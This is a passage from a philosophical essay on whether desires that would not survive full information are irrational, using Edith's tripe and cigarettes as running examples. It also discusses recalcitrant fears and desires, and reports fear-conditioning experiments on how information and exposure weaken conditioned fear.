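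The distinction between "would" and "should" counts against Brandt but doesn't decide between Hubin and Parfit. Hubin can say that the investor's desire should disappear because the shares would frustrate a more basic desire of hers. But he thinks nobody has reasons for basic desires, so on his view no fact about an object could make it true that a basic desire for it should disappear, unless having the desire got in the way of other things. Parfit could use the same distinction to conclude, against Hubin, that Martin's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays should not survive the knowledge that the pain will be agony.

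### A disgusted diner and an honest official

Allan Gibbard gives two similar counterexamples in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Someone who dwelt vividly on what was happening in his companions' digestive tracts might feel such disgust that he no longer wanted to eat with them. An honest civil servant might begin to take bribes if he dwelt vividly on what he could do with the money.

The diner is much like Edith with her tripe. The civil servant's case is more troubling for a full-information test because he is not squeamish, nothing has gone wrong in his brain, and the bribe really would buy the pleasures he pictures. Brandt could tell him to picture the victims of corruption just as vividly, which might keep him honest. But if he pictured both and still took the money, most of us would say that he had given in to temptation, not that his honesty had been irrational all along.

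Gibbard's own theory explains why the question stays open. He holds that to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. A civil servant can therefore be certain that he would take bribes if he thought about them vividly, yet still judge that taking them would be irrational, and he may sensibly decide not to think about them.

Don Loeb, whose 1995 article also raised the worry about the order in which people receive information, asks more generally why we should regard a new desire as an improvement if information only *caused* the change. A blow to the head also causes desires to change. We don't usually have this difficulty with beliefs, because a fact that changes a belief often supports the new one as well. If Edith sees wet umbrellas and comes to believe that it is raining, the umbrellas are evidence of rain. Brandt deliberately described the effect of facts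 on desires without any relation like support, so his only explanation of why the resulting desires are better is that facts produced them.

Sennett also complains that Brandt has no standard for how a desire ought to respond to the facts, and cites the philosopher Kurt Baier, who compares calling someone irrational to giving them a failing grade in some activity of reason. We can fail someone only if there is a minimum standard that they did not meet.

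### Brandt's possible answers

Brandt could accept these verdicts. He was willing to say that some cravings are rational because nothing would remove them, so he could also say that Edith's taste for tripe is irrational because disgust would remove it. To explain why she should care, he would have to argue that irrational desires are harmful or uncomfortable to have. But her taste does her very little harm, and she feels no discomfort because she never thinks about where tripe comes from. Hubin notes that Brandt himself admits the argument "doesn't work" for people who are uninterested in happiness or in avoiding such discomfort.

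Brandt could require a fair balance of facts. Hubin illustrates the test with a desire for children that would not survive repeated thoughts of dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, but adds that there is presumably something to say on the other side. If parents-to-be also have to picture a child learning to read, many will still want children. Balance helps less with the tripe, because pleasure does not usually offset disgust. A hair can spoil even a very good soup. Balance would not help at all if the facts on both sides affected Edith's brain in the way Hubin imagines.

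Brandt might do better to restrict how facts may remove a desire, by requiring that they work through their content and by the ordinary processes of learning. This would rule out the electrochemical accident but not the tripe case. When Edith pairs the thought of tripe with a slaughterhouse, she uses the same counterconditioning that Brandt wants her to use when she pairs the thought of a cigarette with a cancer ward. Only the ward gives her a reason to change, because smoking may put her there, while eating tripe will not put her in a slaughterhouse. But Brandt cannot appeal to this difference, because he counts a fact as relevant whenever thinking about it would change the desire.

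His best answer comes from his late paper, where a preference is open to criticism only if its history contains a defect and reflecting on that defect would change the preference. Edith came to like tripe by eating it, which is not one of the seven defects, so her taste is not open to criticism. The late paper's test also gives the right verdict on the tea, because she loses her desire for it, but not from thinking about how she came to like it.

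But someone has to decide what counts as a defect. Brandt's list includes the suggestions of teachers, and many people come to love poetry because a teacher suggested it. Explaining why this is more suspect than coming to love tripe by eating it requires a judgment about good and bad ways of acquiring preferences, which Brandt had hoped to avoid. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* explains that he was trying to escape a common criticism of Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose in an imagined position of freedom and equality. Critics objected that Rawls had built a liberal democratic idea of justice into that position without justifying it independently, and a critic could say the same about Brandt's list of defects.

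Sennett suggests that a standard could also come from how similar facts affect similar desires in other people, a possibility Brandt never considers. If most people who love tripe still wanted it after touring a slaughterhouse, we might attribute Edith's reaction to something peculiar to her. This comparison is a sensible way to discover that someone is unusual, but it seems less useful for discovering who is right. Most people might share a reaction that has no bearing on the merits of what they want, and tripe would be no worse a choice for dinner if nearly everyone were as squeamish as Edith.

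### Why improve the desires at all?

Brandt's critics object to what his test does to particular desires, while Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions its whole design. Many philosophers hold that our responses make things valuable or give us reasons, but few of them count all our actual responses. They appeal instead to the responses we would have if we were better informed, and Enoch asks what justifies this preference.

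His comparison with a watch relies on what he calls the natural answer, which is that it makes sense to inform someone's desires if they are a way of detecting what is good for her, as a watch is a way of telling the time. Fumagalli, in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, discusses an evidential account of this kind, on which people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are good judges of it. But subjectivists hold that desires *ground* what is good for a person, so they cannot give the natural answer.

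They might reply that theories based on informed desires give better verdicts. If actual desires determined what was good for a person, eating the sour fruit would be good for Edith for as long as she wanted it. Enoch is willing to suppose that a theory of informed desires gives the right verdict in every case, but he still thinks it needs a rationale, because many other theories could give the same verdicts. Without one, he regards the improvement as ad hoc, made to reach answers the philosopher already believed on other grounds.

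Lewis had offered a different justification, based on how people deliberate. When someone is unsure whether a quiet life in the country would be good for her, she tries to imagine it more fully, and she trusts her reaction more as the picture becomes more complete. Judging that life by what she would want after imagining it perfectly seems only to extend this practice. Enoch agrees that people deliberate this way but doesn't think it supports Lewis. He thinks the best explanation is that people believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps to find them.

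Finally, a subjectivist could say that our ordinary idea of value is confused and propose a replacement that preserves as much of the practice as possible. Enoch admits that his argument does not refute a revisionary theory like this. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their theories more or less as replacements of this kind. However, anyone who proposes a replacement has to show that it is worth having, and for Brandt this means answering Edith, who wants to know why she should give up tripe.

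### Sobel's answer and the ice-cream test

Sobel doubts that anyone chose the full-information test to get convenient verdicts. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and a philosopher trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to pick a test whose results are so hard to know.

He thinks Enoch has overlooked the obvious reason for informing people, which is that there is an independent fact about what each option would be like, and it is not a fact about value. In his ice-cream test, the clean palate and the varied order are meant to improve accuracy, and the tester can use them under double-blind conditions, in which not even the person who designed the test knows which flavour is which. So a tester can have good reasons for improving the conditions without any prior view about which flavour the person likes best or ought to like best.

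The example shows that improving someone's responses does not always presuppose a right answer. But Sobel mentions the suspicion that it works only because the person all along wanted a flavour she would enjoy. If so, she learned from the test about a means to an end she already had, and the same could be true of other cases that seem to need idealized desires. In a 1996 paper, Hubin develops a view like this, on which only a person's actual intrinsic desires count. Her disappointment with something she thought she wanted is often a sign that she never intrinsically desired it.

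Sobel admits that Hubin's approach makes a theory of actual desires much more attractive. Enoch objects that Hubin also has to explain why some desires count and others do not. He thinks subjectivists have a default reason to count *all* of a person's actual desires, because their theories are supposed to connect what is good for her with what moves her as she is. Sobel finds this hard to believe. An addict may be disgusted by his own craving, and a theory that gave the craving full authority would not make his good any less alien to him. Williams required only that a reason be *capable* of motivating someone. If reasons had to motivate people as they are, nobody could fail to be moved by a reason he had.

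Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* continues the dispute, but Sobel's reply seems to succeed against the original challenge. A subjectivist can want accurate information without assuming that anything is valuable independently of desire, though it is less clear that the test needs only accuracy.

Edith's desire for tripe shows why. Suppose the only relevant facts are about what living an option would be like for her. The slaughterhouse is not part of an evening spent eating tripe, so she has nothing relevant to learn from it, and Sobel can agree with Hubin that nothing is wrong with her desire. But then a husband whose wife secretly despises him also has nothing relevant to learn, even though he would probably say that he wanted a wife who loved him.

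Sobel asks for an understanding of the option that is accurate "phenomenological and otherwise", which includes facts the husband would never feel. But the tripe's origin is also a fact about the tripe. If a desire is not really for its object when accurate information would extinguish it, then Edith never really wanted tripe, though she has eaten it happily for years.

To count the wife's contempt and leave out the slaughterhouse, Sobel would need some way to tell which facts matter to a given desire. He could say this depends on what the person wants the thing for, or what she likes about it. The husband wants to be loved, and Edith wants a certain taste. This is plausible, and it takes the standard from the people themselves, as a subjectivist should. But it brings Sobel's view very close to Hubin's, because the facts now matter only when they show that an object lacks something the person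 already wanted from it.

Sobel also mentions a more Humean rationale, which is that reason discovers what is true, so someone whose desires respond to all the facts has let reason influence those desires as far as it can. He sets this rationale aside because subjectivists such as Williams and Lewis do not require all the facts. It also would not help with the tripe example, because Edith could have been thinking about something true when she lost her appetite without having a reason to lose it.

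### Who chooses the procedure?

Even if a subjectivist is entitled to idealize, there are many ways to do it. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing between them and finds problems with each.

If we want a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they care about, full information is the natural candidate, because a person who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. Carlsmith finds this appealing but has several doubts. Some people have little interest in the truth and would lock in comforting falsehoods if they could, and it is not obvious why their values should depend on what they would want after learning everything. Full information also leaves much undecided. If Hume is right that we cannot work out what to want for its own sake from what we know now, then we could not work it out from knowing everything either. Someone torn between two basic desires may be just as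 torn afterwards.

To settle such conflicts, we would have to add further conditions. Perhaps the person should be calm, or very empathetic, or should prefer simple principles to complicated intuitions. Carlsmith asks why she should consult the desires she has when calm rather than those she has when impassioned. Simplicity may be a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, but a subjectivist cannot give that reason if there is no independent truth about value. Each further condition seems to express a view about which desires are better.

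We could instead let Edith choose the procedure by her own standards. If she trusts calm reflection, then calm reflection has authority for her. But she may be as conflicted about procedures as about everything else, and a group that cannot agree on how to vote makes little progress by deciding to vote on it in the best way. It is also unclear why her views about procedure should outrank her other desires. Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most of us side with the wish, but both desires are Harriet's, and the wish does not gain authority just by being about the other desire. And if Edith's present views settled the matter, she could not be mistaken about which procedure to trust, though people often seem to be.

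Finally, Edith might use the procedure that she would choose if she were idealized. This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what her idealized self would choose. It is not enough that a procedure produces people who approve of it, since thorough brainwashing could do that too.

Carlsmith allows that the choice of procedure may not always matter. Hardly any sensible procedure would lead him to devote his life to eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake for him. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the choice is arbitrary. But it doesn't answer Hubin's objection, because if Edith is squeamish enough, she may lose her taste for tripe under every procedure that includes the slaughterhouse.

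### The standard that the test requires

Choosing the test's conditions always requires some standard, but not necessarily one for what is worth wanting. Sobel needs only accuracy, a standard for what Edith believes and imagines. If the test is meant to predict what she would want once she knew what her options were like, accuracy may be enough, apart from the difficulties about order and medium.

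Much the same is true of derivative desires. The investor's desire for money is enough to make the crash relevant, and a Humean can say so without taking a view on whether money is worth having.

Edith's loss of a *basic* desire shows that the desire was irrational only if the fact that ended it was a reason to lose it, so accuracy alone is not enough. Brandt tried to do without this further judgment, so he cannot distinguish the cancer ward from the slaughterhouse. Hubin and, in effect, Sobel can distinguish them by asking what Edith already cares about. She cares about living to an old age, but not about where her dinner comes from. This is probably the weakest standard that gives sensible verdicts on the tripe and the tea, and it requires no claim about what everyone should want. But it cannot be used against Martin, who does not care about next Tuesday's pain. To criticize him, Parfit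 needs the stronger claim that agony is worth avoiding whatever Martin cares about, and anyone who already knows that doesn't need to find out whether Martin's indifference would survive the facts.

Losing a desire can still be useful evidence. If Edith comes home from the ward and no longer wants to smoke, she has good reason to ask what changed her mind. She may have finally understood how frightened the patients were, and she has always wanted to avoid such fear, or the smell of the disinfectant may have put her off smoking.

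## Emotions and desires that persist against known facts

Edith might also come home from the cancer ward wanting a cigarette as badly as ever, even though she agrees that everything she saw there was a reason to stop. Philosophers call an emotion or desire recalcitrant if it persists even though the person sincerely judges that the facts do not support it. They have written far more about recalcitrant emotions than about recalcitrant desires, and their usual example is fear of something harmless. Their theories of such fear suggest several faults that Edith might have, though on one theory she may have none.

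### The cage and the glass walkway

Hume describes a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage and trembles, though he knows from experience that the iron will hold. Hume attributes the trembling to custom. People fall because nothing supports them, and the depth below them only accompanies that cause. But depth and falling have gone together so often that the sight of a drop is enough to give the man a lively idea of falling. The idea frightens him, and the fear makes the idea livelier, which frightens him more. He can try to correct himself by thinking about the bars, but by then the fear has already started to build.

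Hume thinks appetites spread in a similar way. Someone who became a drunkard on red wine will drink white almost as eagerly, because custom also extends, with a little less force, to whatever resembles what we are used to.

The caged man's fear is a problem for Hume's prediction in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a later section of the *Treatise*, that passions yield as soon as we see our mistake. Hume could reply that the man never believed he would fall. His fear comes from a lively idea in the imagination, while the longing for the fruit came from a belief about its taste and so ended with that belief.

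The two passages are then consistent, but the later one makes a much weaker claim. Correcting a false belief will end a passion only if nothing else sustains the passion, and people may not know whether anything else does until they lose the belief. Edith, for example, could become convinced that there are no vampires and still lie awake listening for them.

Hume can also use the earlier passage to criticize the man, even though his fear rests on no false judgment. Hume thinks that we follow general rules in moving from causes to effects. The man follows one such rule when he moves straight from the sight of a drop to the idea of a fall. He would follow a more reliable rule if he separated what causes falls from what merely tends to be present. Hume calls the first transition irregular and says that wise people mostly follow the second rule. So the man's imagination has done something like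 reasoning badly, although Hume would still not call the fear itself unreasonable.

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) gives a modern version of the case. In 2007 a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon, extending 70 feet from the rim. A reporter watched one visitor cling to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent middle.

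Gendler argues that visitors who hesitate on a high glass walkway do not doubt that it will hold, because nobody with even the slightest doubt would step onto it. They have not forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would react much more dramatically. They are not deceiving themselves either, since they will readily say that the walkway is safe.

### Does a frightened passenger contradict herself?

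According to a long tradition in philosophy, emotions consist partly of judgments. On this view, fear is an unpleasant feeling combined with the belief that one is in danger. If that were right, correcting the belief with facts would remove part of the fear itself. But many people who are afraid of flying know that it is safer than driving to the airport. If their fear includes a belief in danger, they believe both that they are in danger and that they are not.

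D'Arms and Jacobson (2003), in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion*, find this implausible because of how such people behave. A frightened passenger does not worry when her friends fly or buy extra insurance when she has to fly. Her fear is the only evidence that she believes flying is dangerous. If a philosopher takes that fear to be enough evidence, the claim that fear requires such a belief becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

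Many philosophers also think the view makes the passenger too irrational. Armitage (2025), in *Preparing for the worst*, reports Patricia Greenspan's argument that the view violates the principle of charity, by which we should explain people's attitudes in a way that leaves them as rational as possible. A defender could reply, correctly, that people hold inconsistent beliefs all the time, but they usually feel they have to give one up when someone points out the inconsistency. The frightened passenger, by contrast, agrees at once that she is safe and says she can't help being afraid.

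Greenspan herself holds the weaker view that fear involves a *thought* of danger, which the passenger may have without believing it. Robert Roberts similarly holds that the passenger construes her situation as dangerous. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that nobody has explained what this construal is. If being afraid is enough to count as construing something as dangerous, the new theory is as empty as the old one.

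An emotion must be about something for us to say that it no longer suits the situation. Greenspan describes a husband who feels jealous anger when his wife exchanges glances with another man at a party. He then learns that the two are colleagues who were reacting to someone else's professional blunder. To explain why his anger is now out of place, and not just unpleasant, we have to mention what it was about, a slight that never happened. Greenspan adds that even if a drug could reliably cure jealousy, someone would still have to decide when to prescribe it.

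### What is wrong with being afraid?

D'Arms and Jacobson think that fear persists because people evaluate things in two ways. One uses language and concepts, and the other uses separate mechanisms that evolved to deal with recurring problems, such as predators or rivals for a mate. Each mechanism produces its own emotion, and the one for fear can respond to a drop regardless of what the person has concluded about the glass.

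Their account explains which emotions tend to be recalcitrant. The most common phobias are of things that threatened our ancestors, like snakes and heights. Hardly anyone feels homesick while knowing she is at home, or stays furious about being denied a permanent university post after realizing she got it. We identify homesickness and fury about a job by a particular thought, and no separate mechanism produces them when that thought is gone.

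D'Arms and Jacobson call the visitor's fear *unfitting* because it involves evaluating the walkway as something to be feared, which it is not. This fault is like that of a false belief, and it differs from being harmful or inconvenient. The fact that a growling dog can smell fear may be a good reason not to be afraid of it, but it does not show that the dog is harmless. The fact that the dog is a pug does show this. D'Arms and Jacobson add that facts showing a fear to be unfitting are also the most likely to calm people down, though they may not.

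Other philosophers compare emotions with perceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Tappolet, in *Emotions, Perceptions, and Emotional Illusions*, argues that a recalcitrant emotion is an illusion of this sort. According to Armitage, Sabine Döring thinks that merely having a recalcitrant emotion is not irrational. Döring also says that it would be counterproductive to require people's emotions always to match their judgments.

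One objection is that we tell each other it is silly to be afraid of a harmless dog, but nobody criticizes people for seeing the lines as unequal. The call for papers for Synthese's *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a planned collection of articles, presents this difference as the main problem for perceptual theories. Yip (2025), in *Honing the Haptics of the Heart*, attributes the difference to childhood, when we learn to see situations in new ways and to regulate our emotions together with the people around us, which makes our emotions open to criticism. This seems right about anger and envy, which parents spend years correcting. It is less convincing for fear on the walkway, because few parents teach their children how to feel about a 4,000-foot drop.

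Michael Brady thinks the comparison with illusions overlooks attention. When people are afraid, they look out for signs of danger and get ready to run. According to a review of Brady's book *Emotional Insight*, he thinks this is often useful, because an emotion that holds our attention helps us find out why something is dangerous or shameful. But the passenger has already settled the question. As Armitage reports the argument, her fear wastes attention and effort on a danger she doesn't believe in, when she could use them for something else. It also inclines her to believe something she has rejected, without any new evidence for it.

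Armitage objects that an inclination is not enough to make anyone irrational. You might briefly feel like putting your hand in a campfire without being irrational. And if a terrified passenger boards the plane anyway and makes herself read a novel, she seems to be handling her fear very rationally. Vazard, in *Attending With Feeling*, also finds it unclear what is at fault when an emotion draws someone's attention to the wrong thing. She argues that the fault can't just be that a certain thought came to mind, since a thought gives a person a reason for an emotion only if that person is sensitive to it.

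Döring locates the irrationality in what the passenger goes on to do. If her fear makes her take a longer, more expensive train journey when she thinks she should fly, she acts against her own judgment. If the fear leads her to conclude that she is in danger, she has contradictory beliefs. Armitage accepts the first point but thinks the second covers too few cases. A passenger may spend an hour working out what to do if the plane crashes without concluding that it is likely to crash. For that hour, she treats as true something she does not believe. People sometimes have good reasons for doing this, but she has none. Armitage concludes that her mistake is practical, because it lies in how she uses her thoughts rather than in what she believes.

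Gendler's explanation leaves the least room for criticism. She thinks that the visitor to the walkway has an *alief* as well as a belief. An alief is a cluster of associated, automatic responses, in this case the look of a cliff, a feeling of fear and an impulse to retreat. Gendler attributes aliefs to other animals too and calls them arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Aliefs also explain some of the psychologist Paul Rozin's odd results. His subjects enjoyed a square of chocolate fudge but were then very reluctant to eat a piece of the same fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew exactly what it was.

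But it is hard to see how an alief could conflict with what the visitor believes if it were as arational as a sneeze. Gendler herself puts the alief into words as "Not a safe place to be!", which is false of the walkway. D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, makes a similar point about amusement. Someone who is stoned may laugh at a joke he knows is weak. D'Arms thinks he must already find the joke funny in some sense, because otherwise his laughter and his judgment would not seem to conflict.

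These theories disagree more about what to call the visitor's reaction on the walkway than about what happens there. Most of them could agree that her fear is inaccurate, that she did not reason her way into it, and that acting on it would be a worse mistake. Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, argues that the label covers at least two phenomena that can occur separately, and doubts that the irrationality of such emotions should decide between theories of emotion. The important point for a full-information test is that a person can take in a fact completely and still have an emotion that the fact shows to be inaccurate.

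### When a desire outlives its belief

A recalcitrant fear usually comes with a recalcitrant desire. The frightened passenger wants to get off the plane even though she knows that getting off would not make her any safer.

Suppose Edith accepts that vampires do not exist and still wants her garlic necklace at bedtime. She may still have some doubts about whether they exist. Gendler suggests that we can find out what people believe by asking them to bet, and if Edith would happily bet her savings that vampires do not exist, doubt does not explain her desire. She may instead have come to want garlic for its own sake, as Hubin's conditioned woman came to want to turn on taps. Or the thought of a vampire may still move her to want the necklace, even though she no longer believes in vampires.

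We could find out by offering Edith a substitute. If the market has run out of garlic and she is just as content with a crucifix, she still wants protection. If only garlic will do, her desire for it has probably become basic.

Gendler gives an example from her own life that is clearly the same kind of case as the crucifix. She had flown to Baltimore without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she needed so much because she did not have her wallet, she began looking in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She was searching only in order to find the wallet, even though she knew it was in another state.

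Neo-Humeans need to know which of these has happened to Edith. If her desire for garlic has become basic, they can criticize it only for its effects, such as the smell. If it is still a desire for protection, it ought to be open to criticism, but Hubin can no longer say that it rests on an irrational belief, since Edith's beliefs about vampires are now sensible.

Hubin could respond to Edith's case by calling her irrational, since he already accepts that his gambler is. The gambler bets on red as if it were due, although he does not believe that it is. Edith likewise reaches for the necklace as if there were vampires.

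This is plausible, but it has a strange consequence. In the weeks after Edith stops believing in vampires, her desire for the necklace is irrational. If she keeps wearing it long enough, she may come to want garlic for itself, and her desire then stops being irrational, although all that has changed is that a bad habit has grown stronger. Similarly, the ambition of Ruth, the lawyer who once thought success would make people love her, would become rational when she forgot its purpose, which would probably surprise her. A neo-Humean could accept this result and point out that many people came to love things they now value by equally poor routes.

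### Cravings that a person disowns

Edith can crave a cigarette without being mistaken about cigarettes. The cigarette will taste exactly as she expects. When she says she wishes she did not want it, she is rejecting the craving because of everything else she cares about.

A cigarette can be worth having in one way but not overall, so a smoker's craving for it and her judgment against it may both be right as far as they go. Lauria, in *Desiderative Truth*, discusses Ronald de Sousa's example of Antigone, who wants to be loyal to her brother and also wants to be a good citizen. She can't satisfy both desires, but there is nothing silly about having them. Inconsistent beliefs are different because at least one of them must be false.

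A disowned craving is often less like the fear of flying than it seems. It would be more like that fear if Edith knew that her next cigarette would give her no pleasure or relief and still craved it.

Benbaji (2013), in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, compares recalcitrant emotions with weakness of will. On this account, the person is responding to an inferior reason. The visitor to the walkway is in no danger, so it is not obvious what inferior reason she has for being afraid. The comparison fits Edith's ordinary craving much better, because the pleasure of a cigarette is some reason to smoke, though she knows it is not nearly good enough.

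*Identity-Based Irrationality and the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotions* (2026) could explain why Edith feels that her craving is not really hers. It proposes a kind of irrationality that arises when the evaluations behind an emotion conflict with beliefs and desires that make the person who she is. If this also applies to desires, Edith's craving would be irrational once being a non-smoker had become important enough to her.

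But people can disown a desire that they should keep. A man whose parents taught him that leisure is laziness may be deeply ashamed of wanting a day off. His desire conflicts with a belief that is central to who he is, yet most of us would tell him to give up the belief. Xiang (2025) makes a similar argument about emotions in *Why Some Recalcitrant Emotions Are Not Irrational*. When a person's emotion and judgment conflict, the emotion may be correct and the judgment false, so she should sometimes change her judgment. Whether Edith ought to trust her judgment over her craving therefore depends on whether her judgment is right.

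### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. In Lauria and Deonna's retelling in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (2017), the man does this neither for enjoyment nor to hear music, and he sees no good in it. Quinn thought such a man does not really *desire* to turn on radios.

On the most common theory of desire, he does have a desire, because to desire something is just to be disposed to bring it about. No fact could then correct his desire, since he has no opinion about radios that could be mistaken. He might lose the disposition after a blow to the head, or after someone made him read the manual a hundred times, but it would be odd to say that he had learned better.

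If Quinn is right, the man has an urge but no desire, so a test for irrational desires does not apply to him. The urge may still be a nuisance. Parfit's example of the urge to jump off a precipice may be another such case.

Edith's desire for a saucer of mud is harder to classify. She might be drawn to mud as the man is drawn to radios, and be as puzzled by this as everyone else. Or the mud might seem wonderful to have, even though she can't say what is wonderful about it. An observer could easily miss the difference, because in both cases she fetches the mud and has no further purpose for it.

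### Does desire involve an appearance of value?

Graham Oddie holds that to desire something is for it to *appear* good. In Lauria and Deonna's example, Juliet longs to go to Kyoto. On Oddie's view, her longing is Kyoto appearing good to her. She need not believe that it is good, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who doesn't believe they are. Daniel Friedrich also thinks that desires are positive evaluations, but he describes them as a feeling of need, so someone who desires a cup of coffee feels that she *must* have it.

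If either of them is right, a recalcitrant desire closely resembles a recalcitrant fear. Facts could contradict the desire, and it could persist anyway, as an illusion does. This would explain the common complaint that something still looks tempting when we know it is not worth having.

However, the comparison with illusion supports a weaker criticism than many philosophers want. An illusion is inaccurate, but having one is not irrational. If the mud appears good to Edith and is not, the appearance is inaccurate, but she may be quite rational as long as she doesn't act on it. Also, the fact that contradicts the appearance would be that mud is not good, and Brandt excluded evaluative facts of this kind from his procedure. Facts about the mud's weight and mineral content do not contradict the appearance.

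Ordinary facts might do more to extinguish a desire if desire involves an appearance of need. Lauria uses caprice as evidence that goodness is the wrong standard for desires. Sally is planning dinner with friends. She likes pizza and knows that the pizzeria next door is just as good as the Korean restaurant, but she insists on the Korean restaurant and is annoyed when the others overrule her. Her desire seems mistaken even though dinner there would be good. On Lauria's account, a desire is correct only if its object *ought* to be the case, and Sally doesn't need to eat Korean food tonight to be happy.

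Ordinary evidence can at least partly settle whether someone needs a thing to be happy. Ruth may want the partnership as something she cannot do without. If she finds that her happiest year was the one in which her firm passed her over, that fact contradicts the way she sees the partnership. It may still seem indispensable to her, but a critic could then say what her desire gets wrong without claiming that partnerships are worthless or predicting that she will stop wanting one. The critic has to assume that happiness is the right standard for her desire, and Ruth might say that she never wanted the partnership in order to be happy.

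### Brandt and Parfit on stubborn desires

If a passenger who is afraid of flying brought every fact about aeroplanes vividly to mind for months and stayed just as averse to boarding, Brandt would have to call her aversion rational. He admitted this about desires too deeply rooted to extinguish. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, the aversions most likely to pass his test include those produced by a mechanism that is barely affected by what people know.

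He could fairly reply that the test takes a long time, and that failing to calm down on one flight proves nothing. The lines in the illusion never come to look equal, but a guide who led tours across the glass walkway every day would probably stop clutching the rail. However, the guide already knew on the first day that the glass was solid, so it is not clear that any fact removed the fear. The guide might also have grown calm by crossing an unsafe walkway every day, if it happened not to break.

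An objectivist such as Parfit can judge a desire or aversion without knowing whether the facts would extinguish it. If there is nothing to fear on the plane and nothing worth having in a saucer of mud, the aversion to flying and the desire for the mud are mistaken, even if they last for the rest of a person's life. The objectivist still has to say whether the person is also irrational.

Suppose that Martin comes to agree with Parfit about Tuesdays but feels as indifferent as before. He books the mildly painful operation on Wednesday, much as the frightened passenger boards her plane. On Parfit's view, his indifference is as mistaken as before, and by Scanlon's standard he is still not ideally rational. But if Döring's account of fear also holds for indifference, he is not irrational, since he no longer lets his indifference affect what he does or how he reasons.

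## What experiments show about information, exposure and the loss of desires

When a guide on the glass walkway stops being afraid, the cause may be her knowledge of the glass or her daily experience of not falling. Psychologists can separate the two in a laboratory. They teach people to fear something harmless, tell them that the danger is over, and measure their reactions before they can learn from experience that it is safe. Any change must then come from what they were told.

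None of these experiments carries out Brandt's test, but the results bear on two more limited claims. One is Hume's prediction that a passion ends as soon as we give up the false belief behind it. The other comes from the theory of learning Brandt relied on, in which repeated exposure could gradually extinguish a desire. No subject in these studies has full information about anything, and most are students who acquired a mild fear or preference less than an hour earlier. Few of the studies isolate a basic desire, since a student who wants to avoid a face that comes with an electric shock mostly wants to avoid the shock.

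### Telling people that the shock will not come

In *To remove or not to remove?*, Luck and Lipp (2015) showed 78 students the faces of two men. During training, a shock to the forearm followed one face eight times and never followed the other. The students came to sweat more when they saw the face paired with shocks, and they rated it as less pleasant. An experimenter then came in to check the equipment. She told 54 of the students that there would be no more shocks, and she also removed the shock electrode from 24 of them. She told the rest nothing about shocks.

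The next time the faces appeared, the students who had heard nothing still sweated more at the first man in the last seconds before a shock would have come, but the others did not, whether or not they still wore the electrode. All the groups still found the first man less pleasant than the second, though, and the news made no detectable difference to this dislike. Excluding nine students who said afterwards that they had not believed the experimenter did not change the pattern, though it made the result for sweating less certain.

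This experiment repeated part of an earlier one by the same researchers. FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, lists it as the only replication of that work.

The sweating fits Hume's prediction very well. But sweating in those last seconds is largely a sign that a person expects something, so it would be odd if it outlasted the expectation. The startle reflex is a harder test. People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder when they are afraid. Luck and Lipp found in their earlier experiment that reassurance weakens this reaction at once, while Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt found that the reaction weakened only after two more showings.

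Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, measured both reactions in three experiments with 131 students, using shapes on a screen instead of faces. In the first experiment, after a message that the shocks would now be weak, the students at once stopped sweating more at the danger shape than at the safe one, but they still blinked harder at the danger shape. The difference between the shapes was 0.84 standard deviations for blinking, which psychologists regard as large, and 0.01 for sweating.

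In the second experiment, someone removed the shock electrodes without a word. The students later rated their confidence that no shock could reach them at 8.6 out of 10, yet they had still blinked harder at the danger shape, by 0.71 standard deviations. In the third, a message also explained that the electrodes were off and there was no longer any risk. The difference in blinking was then just 0.02 at the first showing, although the students still blinked harder at the danger shape than when the screen was empty.

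Stemerding and colleagues suggest that even a very small chance of a shock may keep the reflex going. Many students in the second experiment had apparently still half expected one, perhaps through the electrodes that measured their sweating. If so, the reflex fits Hume better than it first seems to, because these students had not completely given up the belief. That would also support Brandt's demand for full belief. But the evidence is thin. The drop in blinking in the third experiment was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated how much each student's reactions depended on information and how much on experience, and these estimates did not reliably differ between sweating and blinking.

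News of danger had a more consistent effect than news of safety. When the students learned that strong shocks would return, or when the electrodes went back on, their sweating and blinking increased immediately, before anyone had felt another strong shock. In the second and third experiments, no further shock came. So a fact can arouse fear without any new experience to support it, even when a similar but reassuring fact does not remove the fear.

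### Exposure and the return of fear

Therapists often treat phobias by exposure, in which patients confront what they fear until the fear declines. In the laboratory version, experimenters keep showing the face without the shock. Psychologists call the resulting decline in fear "extinction". The procedure closely resembles what Brandt called inhibition.

Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, tested whether an explanation makes exposure more effective. They divided 120 students into three equal groups. The first received no explanation, the second was told that no more shocks would come, and the third was told this and also had the shock electrode removed. Startle reactions faded sooner in the groups given the explanation, staying above their final level for five showings in the first group, three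 in the second and two in the third. By the end of twelve showings, no group was blinking or sweating more at the face previously paired with shocks than at the safe one.

The next day, the students again blinked harder at the face that had once come with a shock, even before anyone reattached the electrode, when they could presumably work out that nothing could shock them. The explanation they had heard the day before made no significant difference to the blinking. They did not sweat more at that face until the electrode was back on.

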